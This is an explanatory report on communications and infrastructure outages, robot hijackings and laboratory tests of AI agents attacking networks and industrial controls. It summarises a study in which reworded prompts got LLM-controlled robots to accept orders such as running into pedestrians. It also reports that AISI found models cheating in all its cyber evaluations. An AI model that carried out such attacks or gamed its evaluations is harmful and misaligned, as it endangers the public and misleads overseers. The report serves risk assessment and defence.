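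The official explanation so far rests on a preliminary analysis, and officials and companies still disagree about whose fault it was. Bedford blames a bad installation on a faulty line, while Duffy told the Senat that L3Harris had misconfigured a sound router. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, says it has received no such request and that the device worked as the installer had configured it. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

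There was some reason to suspect AI. Days before the failure, the FAA had announced a nationwide AI tool to help avoid flight delays, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators would look for a link. But the tool runs at one location near Washington and only sends recommendations to the control centres, according to Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US*. Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", but he couldn't yet explain the failure, so the later account of the router is better evidence. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would both look better if a hacker or an AI agent had flooded the network, and neither has claimed that one did, which is also some evidence against it.

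A person made the first mistake and machines multiplied it. Of the three causes, malfunction is the closest fit.

### Three faults at Microsoft

Microsoft's outage required several things to go wrong together. In July the company introduced a software defect into its networking gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services, and nobody noticed it for four months. On 12 November a routine failover, which moves work from one set of machines to another, sent extra Microsoft Teams traffic through the gateways. An unrelated problem had already disabled about 14 per cent of their capacity. The extra traffic exposed the defect, and servers stopped responding. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers, which then began to fail. At the worst point more than 80 per cent were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026),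 which summarises Microsoft's preliminary report.

The failure could grow so quickly because the servers still running had to take on the load of those that were down. With 14 per cent of capacity missing, the rest has to carry about 16 per cent more than usual, which a well-run service can normally absorb. With 80 per cent missing, each remaining server would have to carry five times its usual load. Restarting servers one at a time doesn't help much, because the first one back receives the traffic of all those still down.

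Estimates of the outage's length range from nearly 24 hours to about 36. Microsoft says that no attack or AI agent was involved. This is the company's own account, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI agents. Still, the account is specific, and in it Microsoft admits to an embarrassing defect that it had missed since July.

Most of the other failures that week had similarly ordinary causes. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* lists a software error at JPMorgan Chase, an internal update at Apple and routine maintenance at the National Security Agency. At Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, a test of the backup site accidentally connected it to live databases. Others were security incidents. Someone planted malicious code in a web tool that about 200 companies used, and court websites across California went offline after a supplier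 noticed suspicious activity.

These findings cast doubt on Inc. Russia's report that most of the outages came from efforts to guard against future attacks. The Workday test and the National Security Agency's maintenance might fit that description, but the two largest outages don't. L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued, and Microsoft was doing a routine transfer of Teams traffic.

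### Viasat and Kyivstar

Damage from deliberate attacks on communications has taken longer to repair. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service belonging to the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, so the modems could no longer connect. The satellite was unharmed. According to Viasat, the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

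The German turbine manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 GW. The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller and can run without outside instructions. The continental European grid holds reserves against a sudden loss of 3 GW. It could have lost more than that if the turbines had been running at a third of their capacity and their controllers had been designed to stop them when the link failed. The attackers might then have unintentionally unbalanced a grid that more than twenty countries share.

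On 12 December 2023, hackers disabled the core network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been in its systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs. Many masts still had power but were useless without the core network. People queued to buy SIM cards from rival operators, some payment terminals stopped working, and air-raid sirens failed in some places. Kyivstar restored its services in stages by 20 December. The security service blamed Sandworm, one of the two groups that investigators and news reports have linked to the Polish attack of 2025.

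The attack weakens one reason for doubting that self-spreading software could stop phone calls, namely that the computers that connect calls are specialised. A virtual server is a program that imitates a separate computer, and one ordinary machine can run many of them. When an operator moves its core onto virtual servers, the core becomes more like the office systems that hackers already know how to wipe. But it took people with at least seven months of access to wipe one company's systems, and Ukraine's other large operators stayed in service.

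### One supplier, 8.5 million computers

The failure that came closest to stopping many organisations at once began on 19 July 2024, when the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The update made the software check a 21st item of data when it supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing item crashed the computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

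CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but most of the others had to be repaired by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's main customers are large organisations, so the affected computers included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and some American emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

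A supplier that can update its customers' computers already has a way to change them all together, which reduces the coordination problem that van der Merwe describes. An attacker who took over the supplier's update system, or an AI agent with permission to publish updates, would need only that one point of access.

The CrowdStrike outage is also the nearest real event to Kalra and Boudreaux's scenario of a security program that paralyses the economy. Unlike the program in that scenario, CrowdStrike's didn't resist repair. Staff could start a computer in a restricted mode, delete the faulty file and go back to work. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small group of computers before it reaches the others.

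### Software that spreads by itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so it can reach many organisations even if they share no supplier. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much more damage worms might do if AI made them easier to create. Their model divides the risk into attackers' ability to make a worm, their willingness to release it, and the damage it would do. The report covers only worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data.

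Halstead and Righetti put the cost of the two large worms of 2017 at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours. The makers of NotPetya had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still did severe harm around the world. Halstead and Righetti think that with modest changes either worm could have cost around $100 billion.

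Willing attackers are easy to find. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this too difficult for most of them. The hardest part now is finding a flaw in widely used software that gives an intruder extensive control without any user making a mistake. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on work by the US National Security Agency that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both worms appeared within three months of the leak, which is good evidence that attackers had lacked such a flaw until then.

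Cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for the report considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to produce such an attack tool. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI model, and it had no safeguards.

| Measure | Effect of this AI capability |
|---|---|
| Yearly damage from the first major worm (the authors' model) | Rises by about $1 billion to $10 billion |
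| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 (median estimate) | Roughly triples |
| Expected yearly damage from all such worms (median estimate) | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The last estimate looks high. If damage reaches at least $20 billion after rising no more than fivefold, the respondents must have expected at least $4 billion a year even without better AI. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or about $1.2 billion a year when spread over the nine years from 2017 to 2025. The respondents may have been pessimistic, or they may have allowed for a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet. One $100 billion worm every 25 years would by itself average $4 billion a year.

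Halstead and Righetti treat the numbers as rough guides to scale. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. The survey also finished in January 2026, before Claude Mythos showed how much better AI had become at turning software flaws into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, but they don't think AI has reached the threshold yet, because a version of Mythos without strong safeguards wasn't publicly available when they wrote.

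These figures all measure the cost of damaged data, not of lost phone service. Releasing a worm counts as hijacking, but worms are still relevant to unauthorised action because they show that even unintelligent software can do great harm long after its makers have stopped directing it.

### Emergency calls, grids and robots

Losing communications is most dangerous for people who need an ambulance, and a partial failure can be worse for them than a complete one. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost mobile and internet service for more than 12 million customers for about a day. During an upgrade, staff had removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, and the excess crashed them. Rogers' masts stayed on, so many phones remained connected to them instead of switching to another operator, and their owners couldn't reach the emergency number. During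 the Iberian blackout, masts lost power and stopped transmitting, so phones could look for any network that was still working.

Rogers' engineers also needed the failed network to reach their own equipment and records, and took about 14 hours to find the cause, according to a review by the consultancy Xona Partners for the Canadian regulator. An operator can avoid this dependence by keeping a separate connection for repairs and giving key staff SIM cards from a competitor.

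A grid operator can lose communications without losing power, as happened with the German wind turbines. The loss becomes dangerous when something else goes wrong and nobody sees it, as in Ohio in 2003, or when crews have to coordinate a restart without phones. Attackers can exploit this by disrupting communications during an outage. During the 2015 attack in Ukraine, someone flooded an electricity company's call centre with thousands of calls, which made it harder for customers to report outages.

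Losing a network connection stops some robots and cuts off remote AI agents, but other robots can finish a task on their own.

### Why the networks came back

| Outage | What engineers had to fix | Time to restore most service |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control, 2026 | Connections to two sites | Under 5 hours |
| Rogers, 2022 | Core routers | About a day |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | The company's gateway servers | A day or more |
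| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Millions of customers' computers | About a week |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Thousands of wiped servers and PCs | About a week |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of customers' modems | Weeks |

In most of these outages, cables, masts and computers survived. Engineers could isolate the fault and reinstall software on machines that still worked. Recovery was fast when the fault was in a few places under one company's control, and slower when it had spread to customers' equipment. CrowdStrike's customers repaired far more machines than Viasat's, but their own technicians worked at the same time in thousands of organisations. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

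An attacker who wanted a longer outage would have to interfere with the repairs. Hackers tried this at Kyivstar, making several further attempts to do damage after the first attack, according to Vitiuk, but the company recovered. AI agents that worked faster than the engineers might do better, which is the danger Bahrami and colleagues describe. But the agents would have to keep disrupting repairs at every large operator in the country, because customers can buy a rival's SIM card within hours.

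## What robots can do, and how they have been hijacked

Having a body might help a robot interfere with repairs. Unlike software, a robot can block the road in front of a repair van. How much this matters depends on how many robots there are, where they are, and how long they keep working once the power is off.

### The world's robots

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, and they run on mains electricity, so a blackout stops them at once. Factories had about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). China alone has around two million (International Federation of Robotics, *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026), and the European Union has 712,000 (DC News, *Peste cinci milioane de roboți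 industriali lucrează deja*).

Household robots are far more numerous. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a copy of the federation's press release. That was 37 per cent more than in 2024, so they must have sold about 25 million that year and nearly 60 million over the two years. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods. The true totals are probably higher, because the federation surveyed 238 suppliers and didn't scale up the results to cover the rest.

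Humanoids are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, and many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Carmakers were each testing a few, or at most a few dozen. The federation's count leaves out consumer and military machines and anything under 140 centimetres tall, which excludes the G1, a popular model from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that is about 130 centimetres tall. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, about thirteen times the federation's 2025 figure.

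Robotaxis are far heavier than humanoids and share the streets with the public. Stumpf (2026) writes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has roughly 4,000 and reportedly wants 20,000 by that date. They are concentrated in a few cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and about 100 in Dallas. In Texas, Tesla had registered 1,302 robotaxis by 11 November and Waymo 1,297, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). But registered cars aren't necessarily in service, and Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's Texan cities total only about 500.

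The running times below are typical figures from manufacturers.

| Machine | Number | Time on one charge | Need for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | 5 million in use | None, runs on mains power | Usually the factory's own |
| Household robot | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | 1 to 3 hours | Often only for the phone app |
| Full-size humanoid | 7,000 sold in 2025 | 2 to 5 hours | Depends on where its AI model runs |
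| Waymo robotaxi | About 4,000 in use | Roughly 240 miles | For bookings and help from staff |

A fleet can work for much longer than one robot if its chargers have power. Figure AI, an American manufacturer, reported in 2026 that several of its humanoids had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without help from operators, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026). Each charge lasts only a few hours, so the robots must have recharged many times. After a blackout, they would stop within a few hours unless someone ran a generator to charge them.

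### Munroe's robot apocalypse

Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic *xkcd* and once worked on robots at NASA, made the best-known argument that a robot uprising would fail. In *Robot Apocalypse*, he imagines that someone reprograms every existing machine to attack people without improving the technology. Boing Boing's *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) dates the piece to summer 2012.

In Munroe's account, laboratory robots charge at the door and fall over. The few that get through trip on the threshold, and hours later most of them are in a bathroom attacking a paper towel dispenser. Factory robots are dangerous only to people within reach. Most cars are parked and can't see where they are going. Military drones would be dangerous, but they'd soon run out of fuel and missiles. Munroe's one serious worry is nuclear weapons, where the danger comes from computers rather than robot bodies.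 People have to turn the keys, but the computers they rely on could give them false information.

Doors and stairs remained difficult for robots for some years. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015, robots had to get out of a car, climb stairs, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall. *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, in Scientific American, describes how hard even the winning team found it. In 2018 Boston Dynamics published a video of a four-legged robot opening a door and holding it for another robot. More than four million people watched it on the first day, according to explain xkcd's *1955*, and many joked that humanity was doomed. Robot dogs now climb stairs routinely, and Chinese humanoids run races and box.

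Cars have changed even more. Munroe estimated that about ten million cars are moving on American roads at any moment, and in 2012 almost none could steer themselves. Waymo's cars can, but there is only one of them for every 2,500 cars in his estimate. More than a million Teslas can also steer themselves while their drivers supervise.

The part about doors is out of date, but the part about fuel is still largely accurate. Robots also still handle objects poorly, so one that can walk to a locked cabinet may be unable to do anything useful there. The federation lists reliable handling of objects among the problems manufacturers have yet to solve, and says humanoids often need a person to operate them remotely.

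### Talking a robot into it

Some robots take orders through a language model, which turns a spoken or typed request into movements. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether the models would refuse dangerous orders, including orders to run into pedestrians, block an emergency exit and find the best place to set off a bomb. They used a driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot that planned its movements with GPT-4o, and a Unitree robot dog with GPT-3.5 built in.

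The models mostly refused when the researchers asked plainly. The researchers then had a second AI program reword the requests repeatedly, and all three systems accepted every type of order in the test. The researchers told the companies involved before publishing. Such a weakness is hard to repair completely because a model trained to refuse one wording may accept another. A limit outside the language model is more dependable, such as a controller that keeps the robot from exceeding walking pace near people whatever command the model sends.

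The 100 per cent success rate is striking, but the models are old by now and newer ones may do better. The researcher in the test could also already give the robot orders, while a stranger would first have to get that access. Even a robot dog that accepts an order to sabotage a substation is limited by its strength and battery life.

### Robots that infect their neighbours

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on two models of Unitree robot dog and two of its humanoids. Anyone nearby could use the flaw to take complete control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots within range without further human help.

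The researchers told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to owners. The researchers' published demonstration only made a robot restart. They inferred from the nature of the flaw that an attack could spread from robot to robot, but nobody had reported an outbreak.

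Three months later, a team from the security company Darknavy showed something close to one at a hacking contest in Shanghai. According to Chinese press reports, the team took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, then used it to hijack a second robot that had no network connection. The robot knocked over a mannequin on command.

Bluetooth normally reaches some tens of metres, so this kind of infection can spread only between robots that are close together. It could spread through a warehouse or laboratory with a dozen of them, but it would die out among 7,000 humanoids scattered across the world, because most would never come near another vulnerable one. An internet worm isn't limited by distance, and WannaCry reached computers on several continents within hours.

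### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to help him write an app for steering his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. When the app contacted DJI's servers, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded as if he owned them. *The Verge*, which reported the case in February, watched him pick out a journalist's vacuum and produce a map of the journalist's home. He could also have driven the vacuums remotely and used their cameras and microphones.

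Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI said it had already found the flaw itself in January. It fixed the flaw with two updates in February, although *The Verge* reported that some lesser weaknesses remained for a time. DJI could fix it quickly because the flaw was in its own servers, whereas Unitree's was in the robots, so each one needed new software.

His access also covered DJI's portable batteries, which brought the total to more than 10,000 devices. If the 3,000 or so batteries had all drawn 2 kW at once, they would have added about 6 MW of demand, too little to have a noticeable effect on a national grid. The case matters more because one person with an ordinary hobby project accidentally gained access to thousands of machines through a single company. A company that runs car chargers could leave them exposed in the same way.

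Other people have hijacked vacuums out of malice. Australia's ABC reported that in May 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one vacuum to chase a family's dog. This frightened the owners, but a machine that weighs a few kilograms and can't climb a step can do little physical harm.

### When the traffic lights went out

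The best evidence of what robots do in a blackout comes from San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but many stopped and stayed where they were. The company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. When a car's software is uncertain at a dark traffic signal, it may send staff a request to confirm that the car can go. This had worked in small outages, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that staff couldn't keep up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic and sometimes blocked each other. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first,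 which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, by Jacobs, puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at only a little over 800 cars. If so, the authority's figure can't be right. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, according to a summary by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, of *Fast Company*'s review of hundreds of pages of city records. The authority probably mistook stops for cars. Waymo says its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, which is roughly four or five for every long stop.

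Far fewer cases were serious. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others hindered firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40 per cent.

This is a real case of robots obstructing the response to a power failure without being hijacked. But the crew bound for the substation lost only a few minutes, and most customers had power again by midday on Sunday. The incident was a malfunction in the report's terms, though the company's staffing failed at least as badly as its cars.

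Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less, and given its emergency line staff more training. It refused to say how many cars each remote worker oversees, a figure that would show whether its now considerably larger San Francisco fleet could jam the same way again. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

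Robotaxis have also stopped in large numbers without a power cut. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Associated Press. One passenger saw a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and a fleet of more than 1,000 in the city, so perhaps one car in ten stopped. EVMagz reports that customer service staff mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not given an official cause at the time.

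That July, Waymo cars waited in San Francisco's holiday traffic until their batteries ran flat, and they blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

Stopping is usually the safest thing for a single confused car to do, but it is a poor rule when a hundred cars become confused at the same moment for the same reason. A blackout gives every robot in a city the same reason to become confused, just as it makes every phone user turn to the mobile network at once.

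### Could robots keep repair crews away?

A hijacker could try to cause such a jam. In July 2025, about 50 people did this as a joke by ordering Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco. In response, Waymo stopped taking bookings nearby until the morning.

If someone stopped all 1,200 of San Francisco's Waymos in the road during a blackout, clearing them would take about 400 hours of work, or eight hours for 50 teams. This is based on Cummings's estimate that each robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve, as reported in GSMinfo's summary. The blockages would badly disrupt the city for a day, but a repair crew needs only its own route cleared, and the police can push cars aside or escort the crew around them. Most substations and power lines are also outside the few cities that have robotaxis.

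The delay would matter most in the first hours, when crews are trying to reach sites before backup batteries run out. It would matter much less in a long blackout, because the cars' own batteries would run down and people would tow them away. Robotaxis also can't keep returning to the same spot the way software can keep returning to the same computer.

Humanoids would be even worse at it. Someone would have to drive them to the site, and most are light enough for two people to carry away.

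### What people have done to substations

People have already done a lot of damage to substations with ordinary tools, without needing robots. In December 2022, attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen machine stopped, and a medical examiner later classed her death as a homicide. On Christmas Day that year, two men who wanted to burgle a shop damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, and cut off power to about 15,000 customers.

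In January 2026, arsonists in Berlin left about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without power in freezing weather. A far-left group claimed responsibility. It took more than four days to fully restore power.

The Moore County outage amounted to at most about 11 million person-hours without power, assuming 2.5 people per customer and no power for the full four days. Many customers got their power back sooner. This upper limit is more than six times the figure for the 2015 attack on Ukraine, which took skilled state hackers perhaps half a year to prepare.

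How much a substation attack affects the public depends heavily on the local grid. An earlier attack, in April 2013, did far more damage than the one in Moore County but had far less effect on the public. Unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at a large substation near San Jose, California. Repairs took 27 days and cost about $15 million, but almost nobody lost power because operators rerouted it through other substations.

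These attacks needed few people and little skill, and a robot would add almost nothing to them. A humanoid costs many thousands of dollars, moves more slowly than a person, and would leave evidence behind if it fell over. Its one advantage is that the person who sends it runs less risk of arrest, which might one day attract someone who would be afraid to go in person. A robot would be more useful to an AI agent, which can't go to the site itself, but such an agent could also pay people to go or trick them into going.

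Robots that already work inside power facilities deserve more attention. National Grid uses a Boston Dynamics robot dog to inspect equipment at a converter station in Massachusetts, in a hall too dangerous for people to enter while the power is on. Someone who hijacked an inspection robot would not have to get past the fence, and the robot might go unnoticed because it belongs there. But the damage would be limited to one site, and grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of any single component. A company can also fit the robot with a physical emergency stop that doesn't depend on its software.

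People with simple tools have also damaged phone networks. In spring 2020, arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of masts because they believed 5G was spreading the coronavirus. The fires interrupted local service, including at one hospital site, but did not affect phones elsewhere.

### Drones

Drones avoid many of the problems that make walking robots poorly suited to sabotage, because they cross fences easily, move quickly and can reach several sites in one night.

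Civilians have so far achieved little with drones. In July 2020, a modified drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without doing any damage. US security agencies later called it the first known case in the country of a drone probably meant for use against energy infrastructure. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Nashville who, prosecutors said, was planning to attack a substation with an explosive drone. His supposed accomplices were undercover FBI staff.

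Russia has used thousands of long-range attack drones against Ukraine's electricity supply. These drones are robots because they fly themselves to a programmed destination. Ukraine's government said that on one night in December 2025, Russia launched more than 450 drones and 30 missiles, and more than a million households lost power, mostly in the south. Several times fewer customers lost power in the 2015 hack. The missiles did some of the damage in the December attack, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the drones.

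Physical robots have already helped to black out large areas, but only because people built, armed and launched them for that purpose. Dubber and Lazar's point about supplies applies here, because a campaign on this scale needs factories, explosives and launch crews night after night, and Ukrainian crews repair much of the damage between attacks. An AI agent acting without permission could avoid most of that work only if an army had already armed the drones and given the agent authority to launch them.

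## Laboratory tests of AI agents against industrial systems

An AI agent that could operate a plant's controls could attack the plant without explosives or drones. In 2026, a British government institute and several security companies tested how close AI agents can get to operating such controls.

### What a cyber range measures

Most of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated or isolated network where attacks cannot harm outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its experts build their ranges as chains, so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and a goal. It works alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

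A range is more demanding than a capture-the-flag puzzle, which tests one skill at a time. The agent has to work through dozens of steps and use what it learned on one computer to get into another. But the score only measures whether the agent reached its goal in that network. In AISI's earlier ranges, nobody was looking for intruders and agents weren't penalised for setting off alarms. Ranges made of ordinary office computers also leave out the unusual equipment found in power stations, and a range that simulates a single company doesn't include neighbours that could lose power.

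In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how an agent reached the goal before counting the result as a success.

### AISI's two ranges

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

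AISI also has a range with industrial controls, called "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview didn't finish it in April because it got stuck among the office computers, so the test revealed little about how it would handle the controllers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part.

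A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The improvement on The Last Ones isn't conclusive by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

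In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, although only six of the tasks used for the estimate would take a person eight hours or more.

### A harder office network

AISI then spent five months building a tougher range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. Despite its name, it is an office network with no industrial equipment. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to complete the range.

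Two OpenAI models solved it before the year was over:

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
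| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

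Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' protections. The network had automated security software but no staff to respond to its alerts. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. This mistake matters most here, because getting in from outside is a large part of attacking a power company.

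Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

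A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some support to his doubt about evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the company's network attack simulations, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on tasks that tested evasion it scored 52 per cent, only slightly above the older model's 51. It had no success against fully hardened targets.

More people will probably gain access to these abilities. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, to match Astra's hacking skills in 2027.

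### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, ran the fullest test on real industrial equipment and published its results on 6 October 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes hundreds of devices, including real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones like a working plant's. Booz Allen used two leading AI models but declined to name them, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site.

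The models received the boundaries of the network and some general instructions, but no engineering documents. They met all eight objectives. In one run, a model started at the network's outer perimeter and was acting inside the industrial control zone just over 16 minutes later. In another test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

People had to approve every physical effect before it happened. Infocom reports that the models also needed approval before exploiting a weakness. The tests therefore show what the models could do with a person's approval, but not that a model would move the arm without it.

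Sixteen minutes is much less than the six months or more that hackers may have spent preparing the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those hackers had to stay hidden in three working companies and cause a real blackout. But if an attacker could repeat the laboratory result, a power company that takes an hour to investigate an alarm would be too slow.

Firewalls, barriers between zones and security software slowed the models or blocked some of their actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way and still met every objective, so the defences mainly delayed them. A delay helps only if someone uses it to disconnect the intruder. Booz Allen recommends stricter separation of networks, less remote access, no default passwords and tested backups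 of the controllers' programs.

"A single site" seems less limited than it sounds, because a gateway in the SCADA system already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could have sent commands to all of them while showing operators false readings. A grid company's control centre also concentrates control of equipment in one place, as the 2015 attack in Ukraine showed.

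The laboratory was only a model factory, with no generators, reserves or customers. Booz Allen calls the results preliminary and says the consequences at a real plant would depend on its design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access.

Booz Allen also sells protection against AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports the company's claim that its methods cut such attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in testing. Both this result and the company's alarming findings about AI attackers could help it win customers.

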